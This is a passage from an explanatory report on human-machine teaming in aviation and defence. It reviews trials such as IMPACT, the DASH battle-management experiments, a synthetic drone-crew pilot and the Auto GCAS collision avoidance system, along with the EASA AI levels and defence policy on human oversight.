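2. A software agent recommends an aircraft after weighing travel time, fuel and conditions. Another program finds the quickest route that avoids no-fly zones, and the route appears as a dashed line.
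3. The operator adds anything the software may not know. If the air is hazy, for instance, the operator can ask for a different sensor.
4. The operator clicks a tick to confirm. The aircraft leaves its patrol, and the dashed line becomes solid.
5. While the aircraft is on station, the operator can reopen the play and revise it, for example by changing the flight pattern to a figure of eight.

The operator can also build a play from its parts or steer a vehicle by hand, so the amount of automation can vary between tasks. The design avoids two of Woods and Sarter's conditions for surprise, at least at the start of a play, because the vehicle moves only after the operator has seen the plan and given a command.

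Eight people with relevant military experience each ran four one-hour missions with twelve simulated vehicles. They used IMPACT for two missions and a station without plays for the other two. With IMPACT, they did better on several measures of mission performance and needed fewer mouse clicks. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, concluded that the approach lets one person manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively. The two stations differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much the plays alone contributed.

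Operators could call plays by mouse, touch or voice, but they used the mouse for 385 of 388 calls. The speech recogniser got about 23 per cent of words wrong even when operators kept to its grammar. Operators used voice more for questions, such as which vehicle could reach the runway area fastest.

In the three spoken calls, two operators called a play aloud but did not confirm it straight away, and they called other plays while its window stayed open. Completing the call took 14 minutes on average. The operators may have forgotten to confirm the play, or they may have thought it was already running, which would be an automation surprise.

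### Seventeen vehicles at Jervis Bay

In November 2018, more than 100 scientists from five allied countries brought AIM, a similar play-calling system, to a naval base in Australia. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that one operator managed 17 vehicles, six real and the rest simulated.

In the live trials, an experienced AIM operator worked the controls while seven military specialists watched and rated the system. The specialists took the controls themselves in hour-long simulations with 35 tasks. On average, the team completed more than 92 per cent of the mission and took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder. Answers to a commander's questions took 69 seconds and were more than 95 per cent accurate. Six of the seven specialists thought the system could reduce the number of people needed.

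The exercise showed that one person can keep this many vehicles busy, but operators dropped some lower-value tasks to keep up, and the specialists' trust in the system varied. The exercise had no comparison group, so its results cannot show whether AIM worked better than a conventional control room. A response time of 100 seconds may be fast enough for a smuggler's boat but too slow for air defence, where a crew can have a minute or less to decide whether to fire.

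### A software pilot in a drone crew

An operator who calls plays is still a supervisor. In a more ambitious project, the Air Force Research Laboratory and a group led by Nancy Cooke in Arizona gave software one of the three jobs in a simulated drone crew.

The crew has to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target and any limits on speed and altitude. The pilot flies the drone and negotiates speed and altitude with the photographer, whose camera settings depend on both. The photographer takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good enough. If one message comes late, the drone can reach the target before the crew is ready.

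*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the software pilot. Its developers built it in ACT-R, a long-established framework for simulating human thought, with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It communicated by text chat and could handle misspelt messages. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it scored 889 points, against an average of 767 for human pilots in the later experiment.

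*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared ten crews with a software pilot, ten with an inexperienced human pilot, and ten whose pilot was a researcher who knew the job well. Crews with the software pilot matched those with the novice on the overall mission score, but they were less efficient at each target, on a measure that deducts one point for every second spent near the target and 200 for a missed or bad photograph. Crews with the expert pilot did better than both other groups on the other measures. They also overcame more of the unexpected problems the researchers set, according to *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*.

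Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, describe how the software's poor communication led its human teammates to share less information and adapt less well, whereas the expert pilot seemed to improve the others' habits. Testing the software and the people separately would miss this effect.

An earlier experiment suggests that beliefs about a partner matter too. All the pilots in its 20 crews were people, but the researchers told the other members of ten crews that their pilot was software. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) compares the rhythm of messages in these crews using a measure called determinism:

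*determinism* = *recurring moments that belong to a repeated sequence* ÷ *all recurring moments*

A value of 0 per cent means the pattern of messages never repeats, and 100 per cent means it repeats perfectly. Crews with a real or supposed software pilot were passive and settled into rigid patterns, while ordinary human crews were less stable. Crews with the expert pilot, whom the researchers used only in the later experiment, fell between the two and performed best. A crew apparently needs enough routine for its members to anticipate one another and enough flexibility to adapt.

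The belief that one pilot was software may explain only part of the difference in the earlier experiment. Members of the ordinary crews saw one another at the start, while the supposed software pilot stayed out of sight, and people may be more forthcoming with someone they have met.

### When the equipment or the agent failed

In a third experiment, a researcher played the software pilot from a script with a limited vocabulary. This let the researchers stage failures that would be hard to reproduce with a real program. Some were equipment failures, such as the loss of information that a crew member needed. In others, the simulated software pilot misread a message or made a bad decision. A third kind simulated a cyber-attack. Crews whose communication was neither rigid nor unstable coped better with all three kinds.

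When the researchers looked closely at the three most and three least effective crews, equipment failures seemed to call for quick sharing of information between workstations. Failures of the agent seemed to call for persistence, since people had to keep working with it until it did what they needed. Johnson and colleagues turned these ideas into two kinds of training and tested them on 30 new crews, again with a person playing the agent:

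| Training | What the agent did in the training mission | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Sent and asked for information earlier than usual | More information volunteered, faster photographs, more failures of the agent overcome |
| Calibration | Showed its limits, so that people would expect less of it | Trust held up better over time, but performance did not improve |

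The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with failures of the agent. Instead, crews with coordination training overcame more of the agent's failures. People who already volunteer information may notice sooner when a partner has misunderstood it, though the experiment did not test that explanation. The steadier trust after calibration training is welcome, but crews who know that an agent will sometimes fail still need to know what to do when it does.

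The participants in the first three experiments were students, and only the comparison with novice and expert pilots used real software, which is now old. A current language model would understand the crew's messages far better, but volunteering a fact before a colleague needs it is a separate skill. Lindley and colleagues cite a study in which language models often assumed common ground instead of checking it, which is a reason to test directly whether they volunteer facts in time.

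### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. They concerned battle management, which means deciding what aircraft, weapons and other forces should do. Software companies watched military operators at work, built tools for them in a couple of weeks, then tried the tools with them.

The first Air Force DASH sprint took place in April with American and Canadian operators. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) quotes a colonel as saying that machine support can "dramatically reduce decision time" and improve decisions, but it gives no figures.

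In DASH 2, machines were used to match weapons to targets. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, an official Air Force article, reports that the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than people working alone, with about the same accuracy.

Operators may not be able to use that many options. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An operator with three minutes per problem would have 0.6 seconds to look at each option. Only 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, although Henley reports that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent validity, 90 out of 300 options would be wrong. Unless the software ranked its options well, the operator would spend the time it saved on checking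 them.

DASH 3, in September, moved on to whole courses of action, such as planning a strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the results that drew most attention:

| | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a plan | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
| Viable and tactically valid plans | 97%, for the best tool | 48%, typically |

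The article also says that the machines were "up to 90% faster", which does not fit these times, because cutting 19 minutes to one saves about 95 per cent. The machines were much faster on either figure, and the Air Force may have used a different baseline for the 90 per cent, such as a manual plan that takes just under ten minutes against a tool that takes just under one.

The comparison of quality is less fair, because it compares the best of several machines with typical people. Choosing the best machine after seeing the results inflates the score, even if all the machines are equally good. Suppose seven machines each had an 80 per cent chance of producing a viable plan, and each produced 30 plans. The best of the seven would score about 90 per cent on average, just by luck. Luck could not produce a gap as wide as 97 to 48, but the average machine may have had a much smaller lead over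 people than the best one did.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* gives further reasons for caution, most of them from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work. The organisers deliberately gave operators unfamiliar problems involving space, cyber and naval forces, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people often forgot or misremembered it. But the company behind the best tool had reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them, and the time of under a minute does not include that work.

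The result still has some value despite these conditions, because planners in a war would also meet unfamiliar problems under pressure, and software that stores every missile's range would be useful. Ohlund's team saw no invented facts in the tools' output, whereas planning software in other recent Air Force tests had made subtle errors. Even so, Ohlund said none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan.

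### The missing result for the team

Although the name DASH refers to human-machine teaming, the published scores are mostly for people or machines alone. The final demonstrations of DASH 2 compared people working alone with people using the tools, but Henley gives no separate figures for the combined teams. In DASH 3, operators worked with the tools, and Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen described some of the machines' plans as "80% solutions" and a good foundation. Neither account of DASH 3 gives the number of plans that were viable after a person had worked on them.

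The answer is not obvious, because a person can make a good machine's output worse. Take 100 plans from the best tool, 97 of them viable, and a reviewer who judges nine plans in ten correctly. The reviewer rejects about ten good plans and nearly all of the three bad ones. What happens to the rejected plans then decides the result:

| What the team does | Viable plans out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Uses every machine plan | 97 |
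| Replaces rejected plans with the reviewer's own, 48% of which are viable | 93 |
| Replaces rejected plans with new ones from the machine | 99 |

These are illustrations, and they assume that the machine's second attempt is as good as its first. A reviewer who knew something the machine did not, such as a commander's unwritten priorities, could do much better. The participants whom Mercado and colleagues asked to choose plans for defending a base had this kind of extra knowledge. The DASH 3 operators had the same briefing as the software, so they may have had less to add. An experiment could test this by scoring plans from people alone, machines alone and both together, on problems like those that operators normally face.

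### Digital assistants for pilots and controllers

European developers make more modest claims for their assistants. The EU-funded JARVIS project is building digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, asked 20 people working on the project what worried them about how the assistants would work with users.

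Most of their concerns were about basic design. They wanted to know how to present enough information without overwhelming the user, how to repair trust after a mistake, and how to measure whether a person and an assistant work well together. They thought handing over a task should take almost no effort, or users would not bother. They also asked what should happen when an assistant is wrong or stops working, and who would then be responsible.

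The developers did not think their products were teammates yet. One description was "a clever tool delivering information", and they expected several intermediate steps before an assistant could act as a partner. Someone asked whether pilots and controllers want a teammate or just a smart system. Europe's aviation regulator distinguishes tools from teammates in its classification of AI. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems cooperate or collaborate with one, and level 3 systems make decisions and act, in some cases with no way for a human to override them.

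This evidence comes from a 25-minute workshop, not from a trial with pilots or controllers. The participants included managers and publicity specialists as well as engineers. The group that listed the most challenges won a badge, which probably lengthened the lists. The workshop still helps show what current assistants lack, because developers have little reason to undersell their own work.

### The dispute over the word "teammate"

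Lyons and colleagues defend the idea of a machine teammate on psychological grounds. They argue that when people depend closely on a partner, they draw on social habits that evolved in hunting and warfare, and that these habits make joint action more fluid. A machine can benefit from these habits if it shares its intentions and provides information before anyone asks. On this view, calling a machine a "teammate" holds its designers to a higher standard than calling it a "tool" does.

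The software drone pilot illustrates why that standard is useful. It did well by the standard for a tool, outscoring the average human pilot when its partners were simple programs. Its shortcomings appeared only when researchers measured it as a member of a crew. Cooke and colleagues had predicted such shortcomings, expecting it to give and request information at the wrong times, interrupt badly, and offer little help to a struggling crewmate.

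The same list is a reason not to use the word "teammate" with operators. They may expect the machine to notice trouble and help, as a competent human colleague would, and so may check it less. The word also blurs who is responsible. Software cannot answer for a decision as a human copilot can, and the FAA leaves responsibility for the flight path with the pilots however much the automation does.

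Researchers have also used the term so loosely that it conveys little. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) excluded 111 of 252 papers on human-AI teaming because those papers used the phrase for any system that included people and AI, and did not describe the arrangement further. The 53 experimental papers they analysed fell into five distinct types of team. One paper was about facial recognition at a building entrance, and another was about a crew taking aerial reconnaissance photographs. Hughes and Habli found that common definitions do not distinguish a teammate from a tool, and they doubt that findings from one type of team apply to another.

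"Teammate" is therefore more useful as a goal for designers than as a description for users. Manuals and training can state what the machine will do, when it will prompt the operator for help and who is responsible for the result. The calibration training in the drone experiments suggests that telling users frankly about a machine's limits need not destroy their trust in it.

For researchers, Hughes and Habli recommend describing how members of a team depend on one another. Their categories separate the trials more clearly than the word "team" does:

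| Trial | Type of dependence | What it means here |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 3 | Sequential | Software drafts a plan, then a person edits or rejects it |
| IMPACT | Reciprocal | Operator and software adjust a plan in turn |
| Drone crew | Intensive | All three members have to coordinate for each photograph |

A program that drafts excellent plans may still be a poor crew member, because drafting a plan does not require noticing what a colleague needs during the mission.

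## Flight tests, service records and the evidence regulators require

Most of the machine partners in mission trials have never been used outside an experiment, but US Air Force F-16s have flown with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014. It briefly takes control from the pilot to stop the aircraft from hitting the ground.

The system addresses one kind of accident, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. On its *Auto GCAS* page, Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, attributes 26 per cent of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Some of these pilots are disoriented or concentrating on a target. Others black out in a hard turn, when the force drains blood from the brain. According to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s*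 (2025), a blackout lasts 12 seconds on average, and the pilot then needs another 15 to recover. In a 45-degree dive at 500 knots, an aircraft loses about 16,000 feet in those 27 seconds. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, so the system has to fly the recovery itself.

### Predicting the last moment to pull up

Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a set of slides by NASA's manager for the project, sets out how the system works:

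1. It takes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from existing sensors, and the shape of the ground from a stored digital map.
2. It scans the map ahead of the aircraft and keeps the highest point at each distance, which reduces the terrain to a single profile.
3. It predicts the path of a recovery: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the normal force of gravity) and a climb. The prediction allows for the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust.
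4. It compares this path with the terrain profile, allowing for errors in both. If waiting any longer would make the recovery fail, the autopilot flies it.
5. When the aircraft is clear of the ground, the system returns control to the pilot.

The pilot can override a recovery or switch the system off. A disoriented pilot can also request a recovery.

The system has to work in time, because height alone says little about danger. If an aircraft keeps a constant speed *V* and starts a 5-g pull-up at once from a dive at angle *γ*, it loses this much height before levelling off:

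*height lost* = (*V*² ÷ *g*) × ln[(5 − cos *γ*) ÷ 4]

At 500 knots, the results for a shallow and a steep dive are very different:

| | 10-degree dive | 45-degree dive |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost each second before the pull-up | 150 feet | 600 feet |
| Height lost during the pull-up | 80 feet | 1,560 feet |
| Height 1.5 seconds before the last possible pull-up | 300 feet | 2,460 feet |

A system that acted at a fixed height of 1,000 feet would interrupt the shallow dive about six seconds too early and act too late to save the aircraft in the steep one.

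### Why protection comes third

The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot's mission, and only then to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. Suppose a more cautious version prevented 99 per cent of crashes when switched on, instead of 98, but one pilot in twenty found it so irritating that they switched it off. It would then prevent only about 94 per cent of crashes overall.

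To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The system has to start its recovery late enough that it is not a nuisance but early enough that it can still succeed. The time between these two limits is called the nuisance budget.

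The first rule also reduces protection somewhat. Auto GCAS manoeuvres only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse, and it continually checks its own data. MCAS on the original 737 MAX, by contrast, could move the stabiliser repeatedly because of data from one faulty sensor. The two functions had different purposes, but both acted without a command from the pilot, and the designers of Auto GCAS treated a wrong action as a worse failure than no action.

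Testing a device that acts at the last moment is dangerous, so Skoog's team simulated every run before flying an F-16 at a mountain peak in California. On the first runs, the crew would have had at least four seconds to react if the system failed to pull up. The team cut this to three seconds, then two and finally 1.5 on later runs, stopping sooner if the crew became uncomfortable.

By autumn 2010, according to Air Combat Command, the tests had produced 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, the true failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence). Separate flights are needed to measure how often the system interrupts a pilot who is in no danger, because these recoveries came from deliberate dives.

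The US Marine Corps made such flights with a related system for its older F/A-18s. Its version sounds a warning first and takes over only if the pilot does not respond in time. The Aviationist reports 64 test flights between 2023 and 2025, including 16 to check for false warnings and recoveries over desert and mountains. The system behaved as it had in the simulator, which makes the simulated results more credible for the many dives that were not flight-tested.

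The Navy has moved more slowly. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) quotes the Navy's admission that automatic recovery "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps" over two decades. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy would begin fitting the system to the newer Super Hornet and its electronic-warfare version, the Growler. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, argue that the technical literature has still not dealt adequately with false activations, and propose a controller that adapts its safety limits to the flight conditions.

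### Counting the aircraft saved

Published counts of the aircraft saved by Auto GCAS vary. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated. The highest count, which The Aviationist dates to 2022, is 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

Part of the difference is a matter of judgement, because calling an event a save means deciding that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. The Air Force Safety Center credits the software with saving F-22s in 2016, 2020 and 2021, but Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin is sure only of the 2020 save. The judgement is easy for a student pilot from the Arizona Air National Guard who blacked out in training. The system rolled the aircraft level and began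 to pull up, and the student woke and pulled harder. The judgement is much less certain for a conscious pilot who might have reacted half a second later.

Even so, this is stronger evidence than most human-machine systems have, because the system has repeatedly been used in the emergency it was built for. The count of saves does not give the success rate, which also depends on how many crashes the system failed to prevent. A rising count does not prove that flying has become safer either. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more aggressively, which would produce more saves. The better measure is the number of crashes into the ground per hour flown, compared before and after the Air Force fitted the system.

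Even a large fleet can provide little evidence of this kind. Garmin's Autoland lands an aircraft in an emergency when the pilot cannot. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use outside testing, which succeeded. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate of 5 per cent, so confidence in Autoland still depends mostly on its test programme.

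### Why pilots came to trust it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The lack of false alarms was the main reason the pilots trusted the system. They also valued having seen it work reliably, and they recognised its manoeuvre, a wings-level pull-up that pilots learn to make themselves. Two arrowheads on the head-up display move together as a recovery approaches, which the pilots said helped them anticipate it. But the arrowheads also show pilots how much closer to the ground they can go, so Lyons and colleagues recommend research on whether they encourage risk-taking.

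Niedober, Masequesmay and colleagues (2014) studied the wider development programme and attributed much of its success to close agreement between engineers and test pilots. But test pilots know a system unusually well, and these pilots had helped to shape it.

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) reports a survey of 142 F-16 pilots in ordinary squadrons, which found a strong relationship between how useful pilots thought the system was and how they used it. Only about 12 per cent had experienced an activation, so most must have formed their opinions from training and other people's accounts.

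Auto GCAS meets one of Woods and Sarter's conditions for surprise, because it acts without an immediate command. It largely avoids the other two, because a pilot needs only a simple mental model to predict what it will do, and the arrowheads warn the pilot beforehand. It also performs a single task that ends within seconds, whereas an AI pilot or a drone wingman may choose among many actions for an hour.

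### AI pilots with a human in the cockpit

In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but did not have to during the dogfights. The Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA (2026), regards these flights as proof that an AI agent can fly a fighter in a dogfight. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, note that the programme also estimated pilots' trust from their eye movements and their use of the AI's interface.

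The flights are good evidence that the AI could fly the aircraft, but poor evidence that a pilot would notice if it went wrong. A safety pilot's only job is to watch the AI, and people in Parasuraman's experiments monitored well when they had no other tasks, whereas a fighter pilot in combat would have many.

On 16 July 2026, DARPA announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and uses a switch to change between human and AI control. Engineers added the equipment without altering the aircraft's core software, so they can convert other F-16s the same way. The announcement includes no results, such as how often pilots took over or why.

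A single switch is easy to understand, but it creates two modes, and pilots can be wrong about which is active. The Interflug captain at Moscow pushed the control column expecting the autopilot to disengage, but the autopilot stayed on and countered the push. Testers could check for the same confusion here by having pilots move the stick while the AI has control, without telling them what will happen.

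Trust can also change over a long programme, and a questionnaire after one demonstration would miss those changes. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed more than 200 hours of flight tests from 2021 to 2023 to study how people's trust in such an aircraft grew, held or declined.

### One pilot directing drones

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A Fury, one of the Air Force's new collaborative combat aircraft, in flight for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives", which the drone's software carried out through a series of manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside these drones during the summer without controlling them.

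Developers have mostly used tablet-like touchscreens for this work. In June, *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) reported a demonstration that used one to command an MQ-20 drone from an F-35. A successful demonstration shows that the link works and that the drone can carry out an order. To assess how well the pilot and drone work together, testers would also have to record misunderstood orders, how long pilots look at the screen, and how soon they notice a drone doing something they did not intend.

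The Air Force has already ordered two CCA drone designs into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned a conference that pilots could be overwhelmed. Trevithick (2026) quotes him in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* as saying, "I think we risk drowning people in the data." Proposals range from three to eight drones for each crewed fighter. A pilot who can spare 24 seconds a minute for the drones could give each one eight seconds if there were three, but only three seconds if there were eight.

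Cropsey wants the interface to be as simple as that of a mobile phone, which hides its complexity from the user. This is sensible, but Heymann and Degani's work shows that hiding the wrong information is dangerous. A pilot may not need to know how a drone chose its route, but does need to know whether it has accepted an order, is waiting for permission or has lost its link. Those states may look identical from another aircraft.

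Scielzo and Lin provide some of the missing measurements, though only from a simulator. Fourteen military pilots and fourteen people with little or no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four drones against enemy air defences. The tablet combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each possible target. Participants were told to treat a target as real if its score was above 80 per cent, and they could check the score by inspecting each drone's readings. The researchers made some scores wrong and told participants after each decision whether they had been right.

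Average trust was 3.8 out of 5 in missions with mostly accurate advice and 2.4 in those with mostly inaccurate advice. People also identified targets less accurately when the advice was poor, although they could have checked it. Scielzo and Lin concluded that the first few recommendations set people's trust for the rest of the mission. Their design cannot establish this, because in the missions that mixed good and bad advice, the first three of the five recommendations were either all good or all bad. Participants may have responded to the majority instead. The paper's table and text also give different orders for the advice in two of the four missions.

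PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes research in which one unreliable drone did not destroy pilots' trust in the whole group, although it did increase their workload. Pilots should keep trusting the other drones if the fault is a damaged sensor on one of them, but not if it is in software that they all run.

### Assistance, cooperation and collaboration

Before an airline can use an AI partner, regulators have to decide what its developer must prove. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts by asking how much authority the AI has. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, shows how the agency divides its three levels into six:

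| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the user with machine learning, as some systems already do |
| 1B | Acts as a cognitive assistant, much like advanced automation |
| 2A | Cooperates: completes tasks when the operator asks |
| 2B | Collaborates: can take the initiative, carry out tasks and negotiate with people |
| 3A | Runs the operation, with a person who oversees it and can intervene |
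| 3B | Runs the operation, and nobody can intervene |

The largest step is from cooperation to collaboration. A cooperating system helps a person achieve their own goal within an agreed division of work, while a collaborating system shares the goal and can help change the plan and the division of work as events unfold. Collaboration requires a shared picture of the situation, which Klein and colleagues call common ground. Civil cockpits have nothing like this today.

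The levels leave out some differences that matter to an operator. One prototype in the paper is a digital assistant for air traffic controllers that may take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. The controller is formally in charge but has to notice a mistake in time to stop it, as a Patriot crew does in automatic mode.

The EUROCONTROL paper turns decades of human-factors research into 165 requirements in eight areas, from interface design to the readiness of the organisation that will use the system. Designers tried them on three prototypes: the controllers' assistant, one that helps a crew choose another airport, and one that guides a lone pilot's attention after a startling event. The design teams found the requirements usable, but this does not show that products which meet them cause fewer surprises. Testing that would require comparing pilots' performance with compliant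 and non-compliant designs.

In November 2025, EASA opened consultation on its first proposed rules for the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, but not the most autonomous systems. Developers would have to justify their training data, show how the system behaves across its intended operating conditions, and give users usable explanations. An explanation would not have helped the Turkish Airlines crew at Amsterdam unless it included the source of the autothrottle's height reading. The check on operating conditions is more promising in that case, because a reading of minus 8 feet at 2,000 feet should fail any comparison with the other altimeter.

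### Flying airliners with fewer pilots

Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, and eventually having only one pilot on board. A 2025 study for EASA concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could adequately show that one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two. The researchers' concerns included the lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the loss of a second pilot's checks, and the other pilot's grogginess after waking.

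The Air France 447 accident shows why that last problem matters. A pilot called from sleep would have had only a few minutes before the aircraft hit the sea to reach the cockpit, wake up fully and understand a situation that the two pilots already there did not.

EASA has since focused more on improving cockpits for two pilots. A software assistant could take over some of the second pilot's checks without tiring. But if it used the same sensors as the autopilot, it would share the autopilot's errors, much as two pilots who watch the same instruments miss the same things. A developer would have to show that the assistant catches faults independently, including faults in its own data.

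### What defence policy demands

The main American rule on weapons with autonomous functions is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Developers must test such weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test them again after significant changes. The interface must make sense to trained operators, show the system's status, and come with clear procedures for turning functions on and off. If an uncrewed aircraft with a semi-autonomous weapon loses its data link, it must not choose new targets.

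The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts from these reviews some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or saturation attacks. The exemption appears to cover Patriot and Aegis, the systems involved in the best-documented shootdowns, but they must still meet the requirements for testing and a clear interface.

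British policy is broader because it covers all defence AI. Principles from 2022 require that the people responsible for a system understand it well enough and that it be demonstrably reliable. A 2024 directive on dependable AI sets out how project teams should apply these principles, including by testing systems throughout their lives and naming people accountable for the risks. Neither country's policy sets a pass mark, such as the proportion of ordinary operators who must notice a given failure in time.

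The requirements would have had mixed success against surprises that have already happened:

| Known surprise | Relevant requirement | Would it have caught the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| One label for two autothrottle modes (Amsterdam) | European rule that cockpit equipment behave predictably and unambiguously | Probably, but the 737's design is older than the rule |
| Order to ready the launchers caused a shot (Patriot, F/A-18) | American demand for visible status and clear procedures | Yes, if a test had included that order in automatic mode |
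| Aircraft classified as a missile (Patriot, Tornado) | Realistic operational testing | Tests did find it, but crews' training left it out |
| Delayed identification replies (Gettysburg) | Retesting after software changes | Probably, but the crew also had to hear about the fault |
| Repeated nose-down commands (737 MAX) | Human-factors trials with realistic faults | Yes, if ordinary crews had faced all the alerts without warning |

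In the MAX case, such a trial would have tested Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots respond. The Tornado case shows that a good test is not enough if crews never learn its findings. As a condition of approval, regulators could require the developer to list every known way the system misleads its operators and to show that crews have practised handling each one. For a drone wingman, the developer would need to update the list whenever the software changed, and pilots would need time to practise before they flew with the new version.
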